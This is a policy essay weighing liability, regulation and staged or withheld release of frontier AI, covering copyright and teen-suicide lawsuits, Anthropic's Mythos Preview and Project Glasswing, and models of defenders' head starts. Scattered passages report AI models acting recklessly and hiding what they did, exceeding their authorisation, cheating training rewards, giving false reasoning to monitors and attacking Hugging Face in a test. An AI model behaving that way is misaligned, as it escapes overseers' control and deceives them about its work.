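Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, which is an expected $1 billion a year. A developer with $20 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay only $0.2 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $0.3 billion a year and halves the risk would save society $0.5 billion a year but save the developer only $0.1 billion, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy it. If the victims had only a 50% chance of winning their suit, the safeguard would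 save the developer just $0.05 billion a year.

The largest developers may be able to pay more than this. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites a report that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. But much of that valuation reflects business that investors expect in the future, rather than cash the company could pay to victims. A disaster that led governments to ban the company's models would destroy much of that value just when the victims needed it.

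Even a rich developer can escape a suit. Victims of a scam usually can't prove that a model helped, and if the scammer ran an open-weight model on his own computer, they may never learn which company made the model.

A developer usually knows its own model better than any official does, which is often a reason to favour liability. But the amount of harm also depends on conditions outside the company. An intelligence agency may know which groups want to attack power stations, and a health ministry may know how many hospitals run outdated software. A developer that doesn't know these things may take too little care, even if it would have to pay for all the harm.

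Courts spend nothing on a model that harms nobody, while a regulator has to examine every model. When accidents are rare, this usually makes liability cheaper to run than regulation. The saving is smaller for AI, where a regulator would have only a few frontier developers to check and a single release can produce hundreds of thousands of claimants.

### Copying first and going to court later

Copyright law normally requires permission before copying. AI developers copied huge numbers of books, articles, songs and photographs without permission, and left courts to decide whether they had needed it. This is a clear example of an industry acting first and letting the law respond.

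In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup held in June 2025 that a company may train AI on books it has bought legally but may not rely on pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The law allows between $200 and $150,000 per work, so Anthropic paid about 2% of the theoretical maximum of about $72 billion. Some authors objected that this was too little, but the court replied that they might have lost at trial and received nothing.

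The settlement covers only past copying. Authors can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but the court rejected a request to have its models deleted because that was beyond the settlement's scope. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the settlement also sets no precedent for other developers. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals by early September, two of them by law firms arguing over fees, and says that 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own suits.

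*The New York Times v. OpenAI* has taken longer. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its case has since been combined with other publishers' cases. The main issue is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it damages the market for the original. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that reproduced the publishers' text word for word. The publishers answer that a chatbot can replace a newspaper without quoting it. Their evidence includes a statement by OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, who called the company's products "largely substitutive", according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*.

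OpenAI also argues that the publishers partly consented. In March 2023 it announced how websites could block ChatGPT's browsing tool by adding two lines to a text file. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper didn't fully block the tool until April 2024. OpenAI says the delay gave it an implied licence for pages it copied in the meantime. If the court accepts this, a company could announce a new use of other people's work and treat their silence as agreement, without asking them.

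All sides asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to rule without a trial. Axios expected him to decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, 2026). The publishers were still waiting on 2 November, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

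European courts have moved faster but disagree with each other. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty had dropped its complaint about training because Stability's witnesses gave convincing evidence that it took place on computers outside Britain. The judge held that the finished model, Stable Diffusion, was not itself an infringing copy. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about watermarks that appeared in some early images.

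One week later, a Munich court reached the opposite view about models. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court held that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying, even though the models store only numbers. It also held that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for the results, awarded damages and prohibited further copying. OpenAI has appealed, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026).

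Getty has appealed too. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in 2026, and the agency has a separate suit in the United States. The Munich court has gone further by ruling against Suno, which makes a music generator, partly for copying that took place in the United States, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). If other courts follow, developers will find it harder to avoid a suit by training abroad.

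These disagreements weaken liability as a deterrent. A developer deciding in 2022 what to copy could not have known whether it would owe nothing, $3,000 or $150,000 per book. It could easily have guessed too low, and by the time the courts agree, it will have trained many more models.

### Did the payments deter copying or put a price on it?

A payment of $3,000 a book deters piracy, because a legal copy of most books costs a small fraction of that. Alsup's ruling has nearly the opposite effect on training, because a developer can buy a novel for the price of a paperback and train on it without the novelist's permission.

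The $1.5 billion total is also small for Anthropic, at less than 0.1% of a valuation near $2 trillion. This doesn't prove that the piracy was profitable, since Anthropic told the court that it hadn't used any of the pirated collections to train a model it has released commercially. But a company that believed such a collection would add even 1% to its value would have had a good financial reason to take it and pay later.

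The suits seem to have helped create a market for licences. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes David Buttle, the founder of a licensing coalition for publishers, who says that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed licences with publishers. A licence is agreed before the copying, so the threat of liability has produced some of the consent that developers failed to seek at first, though mainly for publishers large enough to bargain. Similarly, the film studios that objected to Sora 2 got changes within days without suing.

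Paying for copying afterward may be acceptable when money can make up for the loss. Authors and publishers filed claims for 91% of the works in the Anthropic settlement, and the court counted only 350 valid opt-outs. Most evidently preferred the payment to suing on their own, but that doesn't show they would have agreed to the copying. An author who would have refused any offer got the same $3,000 for her book as one who would have accepted $100, and many authors had to share the money with their publishers.

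### Suits over deaths

Money can't make up for a child's death. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies announced new protections for minors the same week.

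In May 2025 a federal judge let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's words are protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims that the app's design was defective. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without publishing the terms.

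Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to launch ahead of a rival. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. In court it has denied responsibility, arguing that Adam misused the product and broke its terms of use.

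These changes were larger than anything the copyright cases achieved. Character.AI stopped offering its main product to a whole group of customers before any jury had heard the case. But journalists, regulators and legislators were also paying attention to the deaths, so it is hard to say how much the companies would have changed in response to the lawsuits alone.

The threat of liability was supposed to make companies find these problems before release. A developer could have tested how its safeguards held up over hundreds of messages without exposing any teenagers to the model. The threat may have prompted too little of this testing partly because nobody knew whether courts would treat a chatbot as a product. The first families to sue had to settle that question for later plaintiffs, so courts also learned from people who had been given no choice about taking part.

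Lawsuits can also make companies hand over evidence that outsiders might otherwise never see. The court in the Times case made OpenAI produce 20 million anonymised conversations, and the publishers obtained executives' private remarks. Settlements reduce this benefit, because they usually end a case before a public trial.

### When nobody could pay

The Common Dreams article argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds work only if somebody can pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody could pay for a catastrophe. It concludes that only regulation before harm occurs will work, with licences, independent testing and the legal power to stop a developer. This is persuasive for harm that would bankrupt any company, and even more so for irreversible harm such as extinction, after which there would be no courts. Defenders of liability have two main replies.

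One is to make developers buy insurance. In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion in assets ignored most of a $100 billion risk. If the law made it insure against the full amount, the insurer would have to charge at least $1 billion a year. The safeguard that halved the risk would cost $0.3 billion and cut the premium by about $0.5 billion, so the developer would want to buy it. A developer that couldn't find an insurer couldn't release the model.

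Compulsory insurance therefore works as a kind of approval before release, given by the insurer. The insurer has good reason to inspect the model carefully because its own money is at stake. But it has no history of AI catastrophes to calculate a premium from, and it may not have $100 billion either. Insurers normally rely on few customers having accidents in the same year, but a single faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. They would also have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

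Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that if a developer could never pay for a catastrophe, courts should make it pay for the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals that risk. They would do this by awarding punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's compensation. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe happened, while it was still solvent.

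Suppose the model in the example would cause 50 near misses for every catastrophe, or one near miss every two years. The developer would be unable to pay $80 billion of the damages from a catastrophe. If a court added $1.6 billion to the damages for each near miss, the developer would expect to pay $0.8 billion a year for near misses and $0.2 billion a year for catastrophes. The total of $1 billion a year equals the expected harm.

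The arithmetic works only if the figure of 50 is known. If the true number were five, the right addition would be $16 billion for each near miss. People could also disagree about what counts as a near miss. A critic might say that the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests came close to something much worse, and OpenAI could disagree. Some catastrophes may also come without any near miss, and then the developer would pay nothing extra beforehand.

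Weil's proposal would also require changes to existing law, as he accepts. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution will seldom allow awards of ten or more times the compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages of $1.6 billion would be 160 times the compensation. Large penalties would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal depends on rules that require them to report incidents and on inspectors who can check that they do.

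Regulation has gaps too. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also from 1984, Shavell shows that regulators set imperfect rules because they lack perfect information, while liability is weaker because those who cause harm might escape a suit or be unable to pay. He finds that neither is always better and that using both is generally best. For a frontier model, a regulator could refuse a release that risked a catastrophe, and courts could handle the many smaller harms it had not foreseen.

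Combining approval before release with lawsuits after it would work only if developers could still be sued over approved models. Suppose a regulator approves a model after testing it in short conversations, but the developer's staff know that its safeguards fail in long ones. The threat of a lawsuit would give the developer a reason to fix the fault even though the regulator did not require it, but not if approval were a complete defence.

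## Can a developer prompt a response without a general release?

Lawsuits, like most government action on AI, have come after the public already had the product. A developer can try to start the response earlier by announcing what a model can do, letting a few outsiders use it, and keeping it from everyone else. Sam Altman defended part of this idea in April 2026, when OpenAI published proposals for coping with more powerful AI. He said that the more time the public and its leaders have to debate ideas before they must decide, the better the decision is likely to be (Lagonsin, 2026, *OpenAI warns of AI shock & calls for public debate*). A company can give people that time without releasing anything, as Anthropic tried to do in the same week.

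### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the decision: within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of security flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and wrote working attacks for many of them.

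No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy deals with catastrophic risks, which Anthropic still judged to be low, so another company with the same policy could have released the model.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let organisations that could repair the flaws use the model, but only for cybersecurity work. The project began with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

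A 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models with such abilities. One week later the company released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered sufficient, so outsiders had little time to examine what had changed.

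### What governments and banks did

The first response came on the day of the announcement, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed on television that officials had discussed the cyber risks with the bank chiefs, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Within days, Wall Street banks were testing the model and the Bank of England was preparing to discuss it with British banks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

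At that British discussion on 22 April, the group concluded that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Three weeks later, the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, sounded less comfortable. They warned in a joint statement that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) reports that the statement added no new requirements but signalled how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing ones. The Bank's governor also asked Anthropic to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and the company agreed, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026).

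The White House took eight weeks to act and nearly didn't. President Trump's staff called off the signing of an executive order on 21 May about three hours before the ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on fears that voluntary review of new models would turn into licensing and give China the lead. Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls its text nearly identical to the leaked draft. One important difference is that the signed order allows up to 30 days for review before release, while Frazier and Rozenshtein had discussed a 90-day window.

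The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The developer can choose those partners together with officials. The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and the Department of Homeland Security helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The section on new models rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance.

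Just Security points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, who may keep their privileged access indefinitely, although some press reports described the period as a review before public release. The order therefore gives the government access first if the developer agrees, but sets aside no time for the public to form a view.

### What the disclosure caused

The bank meeting was clearly a response to Mythos, but perhaps not to its public announcement. Anthropic had already been talking to officials, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". A private briefing alone might have led to the same meeting.

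The link to the executive order is less certain. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's change of mind to Mythos, and The Week's *AI* lists the model first among three causes. But the order doesn't mention Mythos, and other models were worrying officials too. For example, Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026) name OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos in *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate*. Mythos probably brought the order forward, but nobody can show that the order wouldn't have happened without it.

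These responses left developers legally free to release what they liked. The administration did block an expansion of Glasswing on 30 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and Anthropic went ahead a month later after working with the government. But the government imposed binding export controls only once Fable 5 was public. A limited release can apparently get a developer attention and voluntary cooperation, but it seems less likely to lead to binding rules.

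The flaws that Mythos found, like the images Grok made, were unusually easy to show to officials, but fifty chosen partners could not have shown them how chatbots affect teenagers' friendships.

### How much a head start helps

Defenders need a head start because repairing software takes longer than attacking it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped. Each side gets one attempt a week, and its chance of completing a step depends on which AI model it has. Before the game starts, the developer decides how many weeks defenders will have the new model to themselves. Zero weeks means a general release, and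 the developer can also withhold the model from both sides.

Nobody can observe these chances directly. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated them from benchmark results. For Mythos Preview the weekly chances were 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. For Opus 4.6 they were 22%, 14%, 24% and 29%. A step with a 25% chance each week takes four weeks on average, and shipping a tested patch takes one week. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving out the route through a shipped patch, gives these averages:

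| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit is ready after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders but doubles the attackers' lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only defenders get it, they lead by a week and a half.

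In the full game, with two flaws and both routes of attack, the developer does best by giving defenders a 24-week head start. The frequency of attacks falls by about a fifth, from 0.34 under general release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start is typically 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the panel's estimates at random for four pairs of successive models. For each pair, some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs.

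The direction of this result is more believable than the estimate of 24 weeks. That estimate depends on the assumption that each week of delay costs the developer a twentieth of the damage from a week of attacks on unpatched software, and no public data support that ratio. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer also weighs its own lost revenue, so it may choose a shorter head start than society would want.

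Two other assumptions in the game favour limited release. The first is that attackers never get the new model early, whether by theft or from a rival developer. Yet American officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. The second is that there is a single defender, who can see how far the attacker has got. A county hospital can't see that and may install a patch months late.

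Glasswing's results support the game's premise that fixing flaws is the slow part. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. In the game, the outcome depends most on the chances of writing and testing a patch. Paying more people to fix software might therefore protect the public as much as extending the head start. Anthropic promised credits for its own model worth 25 times its donations to open-source groups.

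### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI planned a head start of only days for the first organisations to use GPT-6 Astra. In the game, a single attempt at one step takes longer than that. Their advantage would last longer if the protections on the general version kept attackers from using its cyber abilities, so the public's safety depends much more on those protections than on who gets access first.

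Later that month OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Early access for defenders wouldn't solve this problem, because the model might exceed its permissions while working for them. Jain also described a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly within its instructions may give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models. Someone had to judge how much overreach was acceptable in exchange, but Jain's statement doesn't specify where the bar is.

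Holding back a model may not persuade a government that action is needed. OpenAI's caution didn't end the disagreement in Washington. Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and called the worry that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", while Sacks said the warnings were "becoming a panic".

### Who benefits, and who can check

In a limited release, the company chooses who benefits. Glasswing's first partners included some of the world's richest businesses, among them Google, which competes with Anthropic. Power, water and healthcare organisations became much better represented only in June. Even then, only about 200 organisations had access, although Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

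Starting with software suppliers is reasonable because when Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. But a hospital gains nothing if its supplier isn't on the list, and it has nobody to appeal to. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. Letting teams apply is fairer than making them wait for an invitation, though Anthropic still judges the applications.

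Involving the government wouldn't necessarily make the choice of partners fairer. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials who use a classified test to help select partners could also favor some organizations over others. They think the security benefits justify this risk.

Keeping a model back also makes the developer's claims about it harder to check, though Anthropic did give outsiders some ways to check its claims. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found it the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. For many still unpatched flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the details. Once it publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it already had them in April.

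Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, also examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating, so the danger was genuine, though the model overestimated the number of serious flaws.

Outsiders have much less evidence to examine for other claims. For example, Anthropic attributes the model's unusually large gains to human research and says that earlier AI models gave no significant help. This matters because AI that speeds up AI research could leave regulators far behind. The company's most direct evidence is interviews with the staff involved, but *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* records its admission that this is the evidence it is "least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic also removed passages from its public risk report on Mythos, though it promised to show them to some external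 reviewers.

A warning about a powerful model can also advertise it. After the free credits, Glasswing's members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it wrote. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Jones Walker, and critics had called GPT-2's delay a publicity stunt. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi distinguishes the two cases because OpenAI had only a general fear about GPT-2, whereas attackers could have used Mythos immediately. That seems right. A company can profit from a true warning, and the patches are better evidence of whether this one was true than guesses about Anthropic's motives.

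### Withholding a model is not waiting

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. The company first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, to check that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems. It then used the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human involvement than earlier models, according to a passage reproduced in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. On rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in a few cases earlier versions of it seemed to hide what they had done.

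A rule requiring public agreement before release would not prevent the risks of developing and using AI in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that developing AGI in secret is dangerous because only a small group can notice mistakes, and that group gains power that nobody outside it can check. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, similarly warned in a 2025 report on internal deployment that a company could secretly use its own models to speed up its research without outside oversight.

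For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They report in their summary that 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In a stricter count of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal. The interviewers had invited 182 people, so those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject.

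Twelve of the 25 interviewees said a company might withhold a model because releasing it would help competitors, and ten said it might prefer to spend its limited computing power on its own research. Only six mentioned security or the spread of dangerous abilities. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding a model for commercial advantage or for safety. Ten interviewees expected the need for revenue to push companies towards release, which would limit how long they could hold models back.

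By late 2026 this was an open dispute inside the companies. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers described models that cheated to earn rewards in training and gave false accounts of their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. The more than two dozen sources were anonymous and may not represent their colleagues, but neither company denied the dispute in its published reply.

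OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. On internal use, Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers how it uses its own models. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

If the staff who favour internal use prevail, the public could refuse a release and still live with the model's consequences. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research and build an even more powerful one. The executive order of 2 June does little about this. It lets a developer ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the 30 days of government access are counted back from the date when the developer plans to give the model to other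 partners, so they never start if the company never shares the model. If developers had to report a model when internal deployment began, a government would at least know that it exists.

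## Can one developer wait while others release?

One argument is that a developer that waits while others release changes little except who releases first. Suppose a developer tells the government about a dangerous new model and holds it back. If a rival releases a similar model a month later, the public faces the danger anyway, and the cautious company has lost a month of sales. It may also lose influence, because customers, researchers and officials turn to the company whose model they can use.

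### The chatbots of 2022

At least two companies had a capable chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but let outsiders try only a restricted version. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said the company had feared starting an arms race, and that waiting was "very commercially expensive".

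ChatGPT's release started the race anyway, although OpenAI had intended it as a low-key "research preview" and other customers were already using the underlying model, GPT-3.5. Google then created a faster internal review for new products and released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, the same month Anthropic released Claude. Anthropic had held Claude back from the public for less than a year, and schools and legislatures couldn't use that time to prepare because they didn't know about the delay.

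*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines how companies and governments can make their promises believable. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote it. A promise is more convincing if the person making it gives something up, and Anthropic had given up sales. Toner and her colleagues credited Anthropic with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. They thought the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 had done less to show the company's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier overshadowed it.

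But Anthropic did not explain its decision publicly until March 2023, after the race had begun, so in 2022 it gave OpenAI no reason to wait as well.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that a cautious company loses its influence. Anthropic missed the early chatbot market, yet by 2026 its reported valuation was near $2 trillion. Google recovered too. Both had access to a lot of money, and a poorer developer might not have survived the same delay. But these cases don't show that a company loses its place at the frontier by waiting a few months.

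Restraint may even spread from one developer to others. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article about leading companies restricting access to their most capable models, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, because of dangers in cybersecurity and biology. The companies may have influenced one another or reached the same conclusion separately.

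### How many months withholding buys

How much one company gains by waiting depends on how soon others catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. For example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier, scored 153. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the gap in months depends on which models one compares.

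The gap is wider in cybersecurity. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* with figures from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| What the tests covered | Published | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
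| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI describes this gap as preparation time, during which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. An open-weight model that trailed Mythos Preview by six or seven months would have arrived in October or November 2026. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

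These lags are only a rough measure of how much time withholding a model gains. Open-weight developers can train on a closed model's answers once it is public, so they might take longer to match a model that nobody outside the company can use. Closed rivals may need much less time. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and UK AISI counts both among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has observed.

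### Who has to wait longest

Withholding a model delays some groups longer than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers a developer whose model is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated attackers, such as a state agency or a large criminal group, can steal the model's weights, train a copy on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. A defender such as a small hospital has few of these options. Opportunistic attackers become numerous only when access is easy. Withholding delays defenders longer than sophisticated attackers if those attackers find a substitute first.

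Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still lacking a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). His illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, attackers have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both groups, an immediate release therefore adds more to defenders' capabilities than to attackers' at the one-year point.

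That doesn't settle whether to release it. Opportunistic attackers would have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly its full value. The model may also be more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, sophisticated attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, so a release still helps the attackers more.

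The same reasoning applies to giving defenders a head start. It works only if they finish putting protections in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the attackers' rate. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, which means that deployment takes about five months on average. A one-year head start then succeeds about 70% of the time, a four-month head start about half the time, and a one-week head start only about 5% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and attackers are fast (λ = 4), a year gives an 11% chance, and even an unlimited head start can't raise it above one in nine.

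Commey also compares four policies by subtracting their harms from their benefits. He first scores them under his baseline assumptions, then counts how often each does best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Keep access under the developer's control | −1.46 | 18% |
| Give chosen defenders a head start, then publish the weights | −1.07 | 31% |
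| Publish the weights now, with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Publish the weights now, with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

The first policy includes hosted services, so the comparison is mainly about publishing weights and is less relevant to a release like Astra's. The percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions tested, not probabilities. When Commey widens the range of assumptions, keeping control does best in 32% of the combinations, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33%. That share falls to 8% when he narrows the range. In the main set, keeping control does best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% of those with the most.

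Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanisms rather than estimating them from data. A catastrophe appears only as a loss that the analyst sets. Still, a developer that justifies withholding as a way to gain time should be able to say whom it will delay, since the general four-month lag doesn't identify them.

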